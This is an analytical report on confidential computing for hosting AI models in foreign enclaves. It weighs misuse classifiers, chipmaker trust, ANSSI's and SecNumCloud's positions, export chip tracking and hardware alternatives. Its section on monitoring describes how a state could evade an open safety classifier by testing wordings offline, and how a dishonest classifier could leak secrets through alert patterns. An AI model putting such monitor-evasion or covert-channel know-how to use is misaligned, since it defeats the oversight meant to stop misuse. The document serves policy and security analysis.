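| Category and severity of each alert | Act the same day | When the ministry works on something sensitive |
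| The flagged text | Investigate fully | The secret itself |

Even an accurate flag can give the host country intelligence about the government using the model. If a defence ministry sets off a severe cybersecurity alert two days after a border incident, the host can infer that the ministry is either planning an attack or dealing with one.

A dishonest classifier could reveal much more. With five categories and three levels of severity, each query has sixteen possible results (fifteen flags or none), which can carry four bits. Four queries carry sixteen bits, enough to send the fisheries ministry's final quota in tonnes if it is below 65,536. The leak would be smaller if the enclave reported only a weekly count of "none", "a few" or "many" for each category. That would allow 243 possible reports, or just under eight bits a week. The ministry should also receive a copy of every report.

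So it matters who writes the classifier. The owner knows the model's dangerous abilities best, but a state has no reason to let a foreign company decide alone what counts as suspicious. If the owner could add a category for "fisheries negotiations", it could use the classifier to spy on the state. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that both parties sign a plan setting out what the monitor may check. An open-source classifier carries out the plan inside an attested enclave and never evaluates queries outside the plan's scope. Both parties must sign again to change the scope.

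An open classifier has a serious drawback for the owner because the state can run a copy at home and test thousands of wordings, unseen, until it finds some that pass. A secret classifier would be harder to evade, but the ministry couldn't check what it looks for. A possible compromise is to keep the classifier's weights secret but let the ministry verify the program around it, which would limit what the classifier can report. An auditor accepted by both sides could test the hidden part. The ministry would still depend on that auditor to make sure the classifier doesn't flag ordinary subjects, such as fishing quotas, as cyber threats.

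Local hosting gives the owner an additional worry, because a state that can extract keys from the server can run the model without any classifier. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks enclaves could reconcile privacy with control of misuse, but says it isn't clear whether the enclaves' security assumptions are acceptable.

### Mistakes and appeals

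Anthropic calls false alarms inevitable, but its 2025 report gives no rate for them. In the research behind its classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that an improved version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic. At that rate, the fisheries ministry, with 40 requests a day, would have about one request wrongly blocked each week, and the government with 10,000 officials would have 760 a day. The rate could be much higher for some offices. For example, a coastguard team that analyses hostile software asks the kind of question that a cybersecurity classifier is designed to detect.

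Anthropic gives vetted organisations exemptions from some classifiers and continues to monitor them. A coastguard team could ask for an exemption, but it would have to tell the model's owner what work it does.

Appeals are harder to handle. Under OpenAI's system, a customer that disputes an alert can choose to share the relevant content. A bank would probably accept that, but a ministry would have to either show a foreign company the text it bought a confidential service to hide or leave the alert on its record. The two sides could agree on an arbitrator, perhaps a security-cleared expert from a third country, who reads the disputed query in the ministry's building and reports only whether the alert was justified. Nobody has published a working version of this, and Tetali's talk lists appeals among the challenges.

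The contract also has to cover what happens when the owner loses confidence in a customer. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. In one replacement arrangement, it stores their content encrypted and its staff don't review it "unless required by applicable law". In another, for severe risks, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. The first arrangement could still allow review under an order from the host's government, a risk the ministry chose an enclave partly to avoid.

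### Where the two sides could agree

A state may object to any classifier, however narrow. Few foreign ministries would let another country's officials sort their mail by topic, even if they promised to report only the totals. An owner can answer that its model could help with a serious cyberattack, and that it will not sell such a tool to a customer whose use it can't monitor. The owner would also share the blame if an attack succeeded.

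Some companies accept users whose chats they can't read. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz notes that Meta's private chat mode makes it harder to rely on human review for safety, but thinks Meta was right to accept this. Meta has also kept the feature simple, with no image uploads or image generation, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026).

The fisheries ministry could probably reach a similar agreement. Its lawyers don't need a model that can write attack software, so the owner could block that subject inside the enclave, cap the output at a few hundred answers a day and ask for no reports. An agreement with the coastguard's cyber team would be much harder to reach, because the team needs the abilities whose use the owner most wants to monitor, and it has the strongest reasons to keep its queries secret.

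## How far do governments trust the chipmaker's signature?

The fisheries ministry and the model's owner could agree on a classifier, a cap on output and the loader's source code, then use attestation to check that the server runs what they agreed on. Every check depends on a certificate from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. By accepting that certificate, the ministry trusts an American company and, indirectly, the US government, which can give that company orders.

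### What the ministry has to believe

The ministry must believe that the vendor keeps its keys safe and that its closed firmware does only what the vendor claims. It must also believe that the vendor's government won't force the vendor to certify a fake chip or keep quiet about a flaw. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

Attackers can steal keys from individual chips. TEE.fail extracted them from up-to-date Intel servers, and Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan chips. The keys with which a vendor certifies its chips would be more valuable to a thief, who could use them to certify nonexistent chips that every verifier would accept. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of these keys.

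Foreign intelligence services have an obvious reason to try to obtain a chipmaker's signing keys. According to *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline by ChinaTechNews, the New York Times reported on 29 October that a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive. He resigned on 12 November. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely baseless". Nobody has publicly proved them, and NVIDIA says it has no reason to believe its secrets were compromised, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). The allegations don't concern signing keys, which a chief executive would have no need to handle.

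Researchers have found many accidental flaws in the firmware, including several that defeated enclaves, but nobody has shown that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA deliberately built in a way to read customers' secrets. Governments still have some reason to worry. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. Those governments had also trusted a respectable vendor whose products they could not fully inspect.

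The closest public precedent for a forced signature comes from 2016, when the FBI wanted to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. A US court ordered Apple to write a weakened version of its phone software and sign it so the phone would accept it. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way in. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the government could compel such a signature. Unlike the order to Apple, which was public, an order to a chipmaker in an intelligence case would probably be secret, and the ministry would never hear of it.

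Hiding a flaw would require much less of the vendor than forging a certificate. Vendors routinely know about flaws for months before the public does, which gives them time to prepare a fix. Intel knew about ÆPIC Leak about eight months before the public did. An intelligence agency that learned of such a flaw early could use it against every unpatched server without anyone departing from the vendor's usual rules and schedule, though this is conjecture.

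### France's assessment

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, finds the technique useful as an extra layer of defence but "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. ANSSI published the paper on 17 October, before TEE.fail became public.

The paper sorts attackers into four kinds:

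| Attacker | Example | ANSSI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Another customer on the same server | Ordinary virtual machines should be enough, but an enclave makes attacks harder |
| Malicious administrator | A rogue employee of the cloud company | Enclaves exist for this case, but they need full attestation and specially hardened software |
| Physical attacker | A malicious cloud company | Outside the vendors' promises; use a trusted provider or guarded hardware of one's own |
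| Manufacturer or its supply chain | Someone with a copy of the chip's private keys | Outside the vendors' promises |

ANSSI puts anyone "with a very high power to coerce suppliers" in the last row. That includes some governments, though ANSSI doesn't accuse any vendor or state of taking part in such coercion. It says confidential computing assumes an honest manufacturer and offers no protection if that assumption is false. For highly sensitive data, it tells users to consider the whole hardware and software supply chain as well.

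The agency also has little independent evidence about the chips. Governments often rely on Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products against agreed requirements. ANSSI has certified several trusted execution environments this way, but none that a distant user could check by attestation. In October 2025 no requirements existed for that kind of product, so governments had to rely on the vendors' documentation and whatever outside researchers found.

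A dishonest host may not need to compromise the chip. Cloud companies usually supply the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. Many also supply a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip that records what a computer loads. ANSSI found that no cloud company let customers verify every step of the startup of a confidential virtual machine. Customers often could not read the firmware's source code, and some hosts ran the virtual TPM outside the enclave, where attestation could not cover it. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert their own code.

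ANSSI is harsher still about ready-made "confidential services", which a provider runs for many customers. It says users can never meaningfully attest such a service and should be as careful with it as with the ordinary version. A hosted language model could easily be such a service. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by letting each user check the loader. That would answer much of ANSSI's objection if the ministry could also rebuild the loader and verify the firmware beneath it. According to ANSSI, the cloud companies did not yet allow the firmware to be verified.

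### What ANSSI advises

ANSSI advises cloud customers to switch on confidential virtual machines where they can, because this makes some attacks harder. It advises customers who think their provider may be hostile not to rely on this protection, and instead to find a provider they trust or use dedicated machines in a building with controlled access.

Some customers will have to defend against the host anyway. They should attest everything inside the boundary, including whatever the cloud company put there, and release secrets only after this succeeds. They should also install fixes for the latest known attacks. ANSSI warns against leaving the keys with the company that runs the machines. A separate key service avoids that, but the system then stops working if either provider fails or the connection between them breaks.

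NVIDIA's design for customers' own buildings can keep the key that decrypts the model's weights in a hardware security module. ANSSI says in a footnote that it knows of no such module that can check an enclave's attestation itself. Another program would have to check the attestation report and tell the module to release the key, and an attacker could target that program instead of the module.

ANSSI wants providers to publish the source code of the virtual machine's firmware and to measure every layer from the firmware up to the applications. Customers should be able to replace each component with their own version, or at least reproduce its build. ANSSI also asks providers to support independent security evaluations and adopt common protocols for attestation and for delivering secrets.

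The paper says little about GPUs because it defines an enclave as an area of the main processor and its memory. Running a large model would also require the ministry to trust NVIDIA, which, if anything, makes ANSSI's caution more relevant to AI.

For the ministry, ANSSI's advice amounts to hosting the model locally or with a company it trusts. But ANSSI is writing for the data's owner, and local hosting would shift the physical risk to the model's owner.

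### Why an enclave does not satisfy section 19.6

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's set of requirements for trusted cloud services. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), French state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in the cloud must choose services with specified protections. Such data includes data that is secret by law and data the state needs for its essential functions. A French ministry's treaty instructions might well qualify.

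Section 19.6 of ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) deals with protection against laws from outside the EU. Its main requirements are:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country.
- No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and all of them together may not hold more than 39 per cent. They may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.
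- If the provider uses a non-EU company's services, that company must have no technical means of obtaining the customers' data. The rule also covers technical data about customers, such as users' identities, logs, certificates and access settings.
- The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills, or with help available from at least two other companies.

Two American investors with 20 per cent each would be within the individual limit but would together exceed the collective one. Encryption doesn't change that calculation or where a company has its head office.

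ANSSI says confidential computing cannot meet the requirements of section 19.6 on its own. An enclave seems better suited to the requirement about technical access than to the others, since a European provider could use an American company's machines and argue that the Americans could not read anything on them. ANSSI doesn't assess the requirements one by one, but its findings about hostile administrators undermine the claim that a foreign company has "no technical means" of access. The host also keeps a record of who connects and when, which the rule explicitly covers and an enclave doesn't hide. An enclave also wouldn't keep the service running if the foreign company withdrew, as Anthropic had to do with its models in June 2026.

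SecNumCloud allows some foreign technology. S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, received the qualification in December 2025, according to the technology news site Techzine. Its cloud service runs on Google's technology, but a company that meets the French rules operates it. France relies mainly on control over the operator and partly on technical barriers.

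Some other European governments have not wanted to go as far. In July 2024, CNIL, France's data protection regulator, complained in *Cloud* (2024) that the draft EU certification scheme for cloud services no longer let providers show, as SecNumCloud does, that they protected data from foreign powers. It called for that guarantee to be restored.

### The small computers inside Intel and AMD chips

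SecNumCloud sets rules for the company that runs the servers, but not for the processors inside them. Most modern Intel processors contain a second, smaller computer called the Converged Security and Management Engine. AMD's equivalent is the Platform Security Processor. Both run the vendor's firmware beneath the operating system and the hypervisor, where ordinary security software can't monitor them.

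John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures who used to direct a British government programme on secure hardware, told Techzine that Intel's Management Engine has its own memory, clock and network software. It shares the main computer's network address, so a firewall can't distinguish its traffic from the rest. Goodacre thinks a state could use the engine to extract information from a machine.

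Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French institute EURECOM, has built firmware backdoors to show that they work. He confirmed to Techzine that SecNumCloud has no direct requirement to prevent them. But he thinks only the best-resourced attackers could get past isolated networks and constant monitoring to use one. Goodacre replies that a filter at the network's edge can't recognise the traffic it is supposed to stop.

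The two men agree that the weakness exists but disagree, mainly about who could exploit it. Francillon's answer should satisfy a hospital worried about criminals. It is less reassuring for the fisheries ministry under foreign hosting, because the ministry fears a well-resourced attacker who controls the building. Under local hosting, the ministry could put the server on a network with no route to the outside, so it would hardly matter whether a firewall could recognise the engine's traffic.

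Techzine does cite real attacks on these engines. The security firm Eclypsium found that most of the devices it examined still had known flaws in Intel's engine years after they became public, and the Conti ransomware group wrote code to exploit them. These are cases of poor maintenance and ordinary crime, and they don't show that Intel built a backdoor or that the US government has used one. Goodacre's written risk analysis concerns Intel's vPro line, which is mainly for business PCs, so it may not apply to servers. The article includes no reply from Intel or AMD.

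AMD's security processor produces the attestation reports for SEV-SNP enclaves, so someone with a backdoor into it could forge any report. Intel's TDX should keep the management engine out of an enclave's memory, as it does the hypervisor, but the ministry has to trust Intel on this because it can't inspect the firmware or the chip.

Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director, acknowledges that every cloud service depends on parts whose design and updates Europe doesn't fully control. He calls it "pure fantasy" to think that only services built on American cloud technology have this problem. SecNumCloud protects against foreign legal orders and against a foreign government shutting a service down. Strubel describes it as a cybersecurity tool and says it was never an industrial policy.

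### Can Washington order a chipmaker to help?

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), a US law passed in 2024, widened the range of companies that must assist with foreign surveillance. Techzine interprets the law as explicitly covering hardware makers such as Intel and AMD, which could receive secret orders to cooperate from intelligence agencies.

That overstates what the law says. The 2024 text added other service providers with access to equipment used to transmit or store communications, but it doesn't name chipmakers. A company that sells a processor and never touches it again fits that description poorly. One that sends firmware updates or runs an attestation service for the chip might fit better, and a government lawyer would have an incentive to argue so. Even then, signing a false certificate would go a step further than helping to collect someone's messages.

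Techzine gives no example of such an order. It reports that the law was due to expire on 20 April 2026 and that Congress extended it by 45 days while debating reforms. The ministry's lawyers should read the wording in force when they sign a contract, but they shouldn't expect it to settle the matter. The public would not normally learn of a secret order, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence in either direction.

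### China and the H20

China has gone further than France by publicly questioning a vendor about its chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors.

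According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator based its accusation on two claims: that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) linked the lawmakers' call to the Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress. None of these accounts mentions a test on an H20.

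So the regulator had evidence that some American politicians wanted such features and that someone thought NVIDIA could build them, but it offered no evidence that the H20 contained them. NVIDIA's denial is hard for outsiders to check either, because the firmware is closed. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States over these chips, and the accusation would have been useful to China whether or not the regulator believed it. Relations have not improved since. *AI and spies* reports that in November 2026 Beijing accused Washington of using the spying claims around NVIDIA as a pretext for a technological "blockade".

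The H20 complaint was about tracking and shutdown, whereas the ministry most fears that the chip will reveal a treaty draft. A chip can report its location without revealing the draft. But both worries arise because a government that can't inspect the firmware can't rule out functions the vendor hasn't described.

### Location checks in exported chips

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

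*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the bill as drafted would allow several methods, including inspections of data centres, statements by companies and signals from the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law took effect to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department would choose the kind of mechanism, so the chips might never have to send signals.

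In a signal-based location check, a server at a known location could send the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Anyone who had extracted the chip's key could cheat by putting a small computer near the server to sign replies in the chip's place.

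The ministry might welcome such a feature, because ordinary attestation reports do not show where a machine is. A timed reply would show whether the machine was in roughly the promised region, but it would not show whether it was in a guarded data centre or an intelligence laboratory in the same city.

Accounts differ on whether NVIDIA can build the feature. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes a related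 tool that NVIDIA already sells, Fleet Intelligence. Announced in December 2025, it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

In mid-November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The short notice doesn't name the Chip Security Act. Congress had not yet settled the final text.

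For a foreign government, the bill is better evidence than anything in the H20 dispute. It shows that Congress is willing to consider requiring American companies to add functions to exported chips for national security. The bill would impose this requirement openly, and only to verify location. A state that wants to trust the chips has to assume that no similar requirement exists in secret.

### When a state distrusts its own supplier

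The United States has been similarly suspicious of an American company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

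The case is awkward evidence because the designation followed a dispute over how the government could use the model. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on the 13th to rehear its case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

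Whatever the Pentagon's motives, other governments can make the same argument. If an American company's control over its model is a risk to the American military, a foreign ministry could reasonably say the same about that company, or about a chipmaker that controls the firmware on the chips running the model. An enclave would address only part of this risk, because attestation could reveal a swapped model but not what the owner had trained into the original.

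### What states have been willing to send

Several governments have nevertheless begun to invest in the technique or try it out. In January 2026 the British government published *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information that describes a joint research programme of its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. "Verifiable confidential compute" is one of eight areas the programme may explore. Others include attestation that covers model weights as well as hardware and software, and ways to stop people copying the weights.

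Britain is interested in the technology but thinks it needs more work. The call is for better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance, and is explicitly not a procurement. The programme is also meant to help make Britain a trusted place to develop and run frontier AI, so Britain is thinking at least partly as a future host. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, which gives the programme a lot of expertise but might lead foreign customers to prefer a different auditor.

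The American agreement shows even less about trust in chips. On 27 March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards body NIST, agreed to do research with OpenMined, whose software ran both of the enclave experiments described earlier. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to test AI systems when the data, models or questions must stay confidential, for reasons such as national security. It names OpenMined's PySyft software but doesn't mention enclaves. The United States also has less to fear from a compelled signature, because its own government would be compelling the chipmaker to sign.

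Singapore has shown more trust than either. Its AI Safety Institute sent unreleased test prompts to Google's enclave for the Gemini evaluation, though it could have replaced any that leaked.

| State | What it has done | Most sensitive data involved | Trust shown in the vendor's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Tested a Google model in Google's enclave | Unreleased test prompts | Enough for secrets it could replace |
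| Britain | Rehearsed with Anthropic; started a research programme | Public test questions | Interest, with a request for stronger assurance |
| United States | Research agreement with OpenMined | None announced | Little evidence; the vendors are its own |
| France | Recommends enclaves as an extra layer | State data, in clouds that meet its rules | Not enough to rely on with a hostile host |
| China | Summoned NVIDIA over the H20 | None announced | Official suspicion |

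None of these governments has announced sending anything like a negotiating position to an enclave on machines run by a foreign host it distrusted. Some may have done so secretly, but the ministry can't learn from those cases.

France's practice is probably the most useful guide. France lets qualified providers process sensitive state data on American processors whose firmware it can't fully inspect, but it doesn't accept an enclave as a substitute for control over the company that runs them. These positions are consistent because a chipmaker with a hidden backdoor would still have to get the data out of a building and a network controlled by another company, which under French rules must be European. If the host is also foreign, the same government may be able to give orders to both companies, and the confidentiality of the ministry's drafts would then depend on that government choosing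 not to use this power.

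## What could reduce reliance on one chipmaker and one host?

If one government can give orders to both the host and the chipmaker, the ministry has reason to rely less on each. It could do some of their checking itself, use different hardware, help guard the building, or try encryption that needs no trusted chip. Most of these options would reduce its reliance on one company but still leave it relying on another.

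### A verifier run by the ministry

In the 2026 Gemini evaluations, Google checked the attestation of its own enclave. Microsoft's cloud offers a similar checking service, which *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls a proprietary black box because the customer gets Microsoft's signature on the result instead of evidence from the chip. A ministry with its own verifier checks the chip's report and certificates itself, so the host can't approve a tampered server by changing a setting in its own service.

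The technology for checking an Intel report is ready. The check takes only public certificates and some arithmetic, and the blockchain company Automata has programs that do it on eleven public networks. The ministry's main expense would be staff to update the list of accepted hashes after every fix. Several small states could share the upkeep of one open-source verifier while each ran its own copy.

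How much the verifier can see depends on the cloud provider. On Microsoft's cloud, Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and that layer reports on the customer's software. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy was built from it.

Google passes on Intel's report unchanged but leaves a different gap. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and contain small programs that the operating system runs. An attack called BadAML uses those programs to read and change the machine's private memory. Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but according to the same essay, Google publishes no signed values to compare the measurements with. Attestation of every layer, which ANSSI has requested, would cover gaps like these.

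If the ministry runs its own verifier, it does not have to trust the host's claims about the software. The verifier will still accept any report with a valid chipmaker's signature, including one forged with a stolen key.

### Open designs for the root of trust

Caliptra and OpenTitan are published designs for the part of a chip that proves the chip's identity. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chipmakers can build into larger processors, where it measures the firmware at startup and signs reports. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, began as a design for a separate security chip. A government's engineers can check the circuits and firmware of both designs for backdoors, which they can't do with the closed equivalents in most of today's servers.

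Caliptra also lets a machine's owner add random data to the factory secret after delivery. Someone who copied the secret at the factory could not work out the new key from it. This would help a ministry that owned its server, but a foreign host would own the machine and add the data itself.

A published design doesn't prove that the chip in the server matches it. The root of trust is also only a small part of a processor, and the rest stays closed. An open root of trust would not have stopped TEE.fail from reading a program's signing keys off the memory wires, because it doesn't change how the processor encrypts its memory.

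The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build an open enclave that resists physical attack. One of its projects is a signing chip that stores no key. The chip would regenerate the key each time from tiny variations in its own silicon, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Another project would let people inspect a finished chip without damaging it. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full enclave still needs a feasibility study.

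An open root of trust would cost the ministry little, but the ministry can't add one to an existing processor, so it has to wait until hosts buy chips that contain one.

### Huawei's accelerator without a CPU enclave

A state with its own chip industry could protect its own AI chips. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, designed an enclave for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a chip for AI calculations that plugs into an ordinary server. Most of them worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich. An expanded account, *GUARDAIN* by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes how a query would pass through it:

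1. The model owner and the ministry each check the chip's attestation and agree on separate keys with it.
2. They send the weights and the query in encrypted form, and the host copies both into the chip's memory.
3. The chip cuts off the host's access to that memory. Only then does it decrypt anything.
4. The chip compares the operations the host has queued with a signed list, so the host can't slip in a command that copies the weights out.
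5. After running the model, the chip encrypts the answer with the ministry's key, erases the query and lets the host collect the result.

This design needs no CPU enclave, unlike NVIDIA's confidential mode, so neither Intel nor AMD has to be trustworthy. Someone tapping the CPU's memory wires would record only encrypted data.

The protection barely slows the model once it is loaded. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, it slowed a model with 125 million weights by 0.91 per cent and one with 8 billion by 0.028 per cent. But with inputs of 50 tokens, it slowed the smaller model by 16 per cent, because the fixed work of encryption took up a larger share of the short run. The researchers changed the chip's firmware and software but not its hardware.

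Scale is the main obstacle. The prototype protects one chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, which ran out when a model with 13 billion weights read more than 2,000 tokens. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 63 such chips. The chips would have to encrypt everything they sent each other. The 910A's processor cores can encrypt about 1.6 to 6.1 gigabytes a second, while the link between chips carries 60 gigabytes a second. Dhar and colleagues say that larger set-ups would need dedicated encryption hardware. The prototype also serves only one customer at a time and does not address side channels.

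Huawei still certifies the chip's key and signs its firmware. China could use such a chip to avoid relying on foreign chipmakers, but the fisheries ministry would only replace an American vendor with a Chinese one. An American model owner would probably refuse to send its weights to a chip that Huawei vouches for.

### Why a second chipmaker may not help

It seems safer to rely on two chipmakers than on one, but this depends on what each chip does. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is a 5 per cent chance that an intelligence service has compromised any given chipmaker. The ministry's draft passes through an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, and both handle it in readable form, so either can leak it. The draft is safe only if both companies are sound:

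1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

If each of two vendors has an independent 5 per cent risk of compromise, and an attacker needs to compromise only one, the total risk is 9.75 per cent, almost twice the risk with one vendor. A third chip that handles readable data would raise it to 14.3 per cent. With two vendors, the risk falls to 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05) only if an attacker must compromise both.

The arithmetic holds only if the two compromises are independent. If one government could compel both companies and always did so together, the risk in either arrangement would be 5 per cent, the same as with one vendor, so requiring both to fail would add no protection.

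The Ritual employee's essay on physical integrity draws the same distinction for whole machines. Having more operators run the same calculation makes tampering easier to catch, because one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. But each operator that holds a secret can also leak it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that blockchains, which many computers run together, do not by themselves keep data confidential. The ministry could send one legal question to three hosts to catch a dishonest answer, but any of the three could then leak its draft.

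The ministry might do better to remove a vendor. It could run the whole model in a CPU enclave without NVIDIA hardware, which in the invented example cuts the risk from 9.75 to 5 per cent. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that models of 3 to 4 billion weights ran about 14 times slower inside Intel TDX than on an unprotected GPU. They were already 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU, so nearly all the slowdown came from giving up the GPU.

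*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a compromise in which a confidential virtual machine keeps the readable query and sends only disguised numbers to an unprotected GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. The ministry then doesn't need to trust the GPU with its drafts. But the model's owner has to load the weights onto that GPU, where a separate host could copy them, so the method suits only owners that run their own machines.

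### Where two approvals do help

A model's owner can avoid relying on a single service to release the key to the weights by splitting the key between two. The owner generates a random number as long as the key, combines the two mathematically, and gives the random number to one service and the result to the other. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key. Each service sends its share to the enclave only after running its own check, so a bribed employee or a faulty verifier at one service isn't enough to release the weights.

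If each of the two services had a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad request, and their failures were independent, the chance of both approving it would be 0.25 per cent. To make their failures more independent, the services should use different staff and software, and preferably answer to different governments. A ministry that ran one of them could also refuse to start a loader it hadn't approved.

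Both services would still rely on the same Intel signature, so both could accept the same forged report. Apple's rule that some attestations need two independent roots of trust would deal with that problem, but the second vendor's signature can't stop a compromised Intel chip from leaking a draft while processing it.

Requiring two approvals is practical today, but the main drawback is lower reliability. If each approval service works 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both work about 98 per cent of the time. The ministry could then be unable to start its model for about seven days a year instead of four. Splitting the key among three services, so that any two are enough, would avoid most of this downtime.

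### Proving that a machine is in a known data centre

Attestation reports don't show where a chip is located. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests establishing this with an identifier that is unique to each Intel CPU and already linked to its reports. The cloud company would publish a list of the CPU identifiers in its data centres, and the ministry's verifier would accept only CPUs on the list. The company couldn't change a CPU's identifier without Intel's involvement.

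Intel has specified a more formal version called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. A factory reset cancels the statement, so an operator that suspects a key was stolen can start over. When the Ritual employee wrote, Intel hadn't released the tools for this, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

An alliance called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a given machine. It plans to add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but so far it has only the witnesses. They have to verify one processor at a time, which would be impractical for a large cloud company but manageable for a ministry that rented four servers and could send an engineer to look at them.

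All these schemes make it harder for an outsider to pass off a machine in a private laboratory as part of a reputable cloud. But they don't protect the ministry from the operator, who decides which machines to vouch for and who may enter the building.

### Guards, seals and choosing by lot

The ministry can rule out a secret attack on the memory wires only if the host can't open the server alone. The two sides could keep the server in a cage with a lock from each of them, cameras both can watch, and numbered seals both inspect, so that neither could open it without the other knowing.

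Seals reveal that someone has been inside only after it has happened. That may be enough for the ministry, which can stop sending drafts, but not for the model's owner, who can't recall stolen weights. The owner would want a case that erases the keys when someone opens it, as many hardware security modules do. Building such a case around an AI server is harder, because eight GPUs give off more than ten kilowatts of heat and technicians have to replace parts that fail.

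The bigger obstacle is that a host would have to let a foreign government's guards into its data centre, or the ministry would have to let a foreign company's guards into its own building. Estonia has an unusual arrangement with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important state records in a data centre that a treaty protects much like an embassy. But Estonia controls that site and keeps its own records there. If the ministry ran an AI server in such a place, the model's owner would face the same risk as in the ministry's basement. A site that served both sides would need guards from both, and none of the experiments with shared enclaves had such a site.

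Random choice could make tampering harder. If the ministry buys its processors from general stock instead of ordering them under its own name, a vendor or spy can't easily prepare a special chip for it. The ministry could also examine a random sample. If someone has altered 10 processors in a batch of 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

The ministry would then have to recognise the alteration. Taking a modern processor apart layer by layer destroys it, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't publish full designs to compare it with. Comparing the chips with each other might reveal a change made to a few, but not a backdoor built into all of them.

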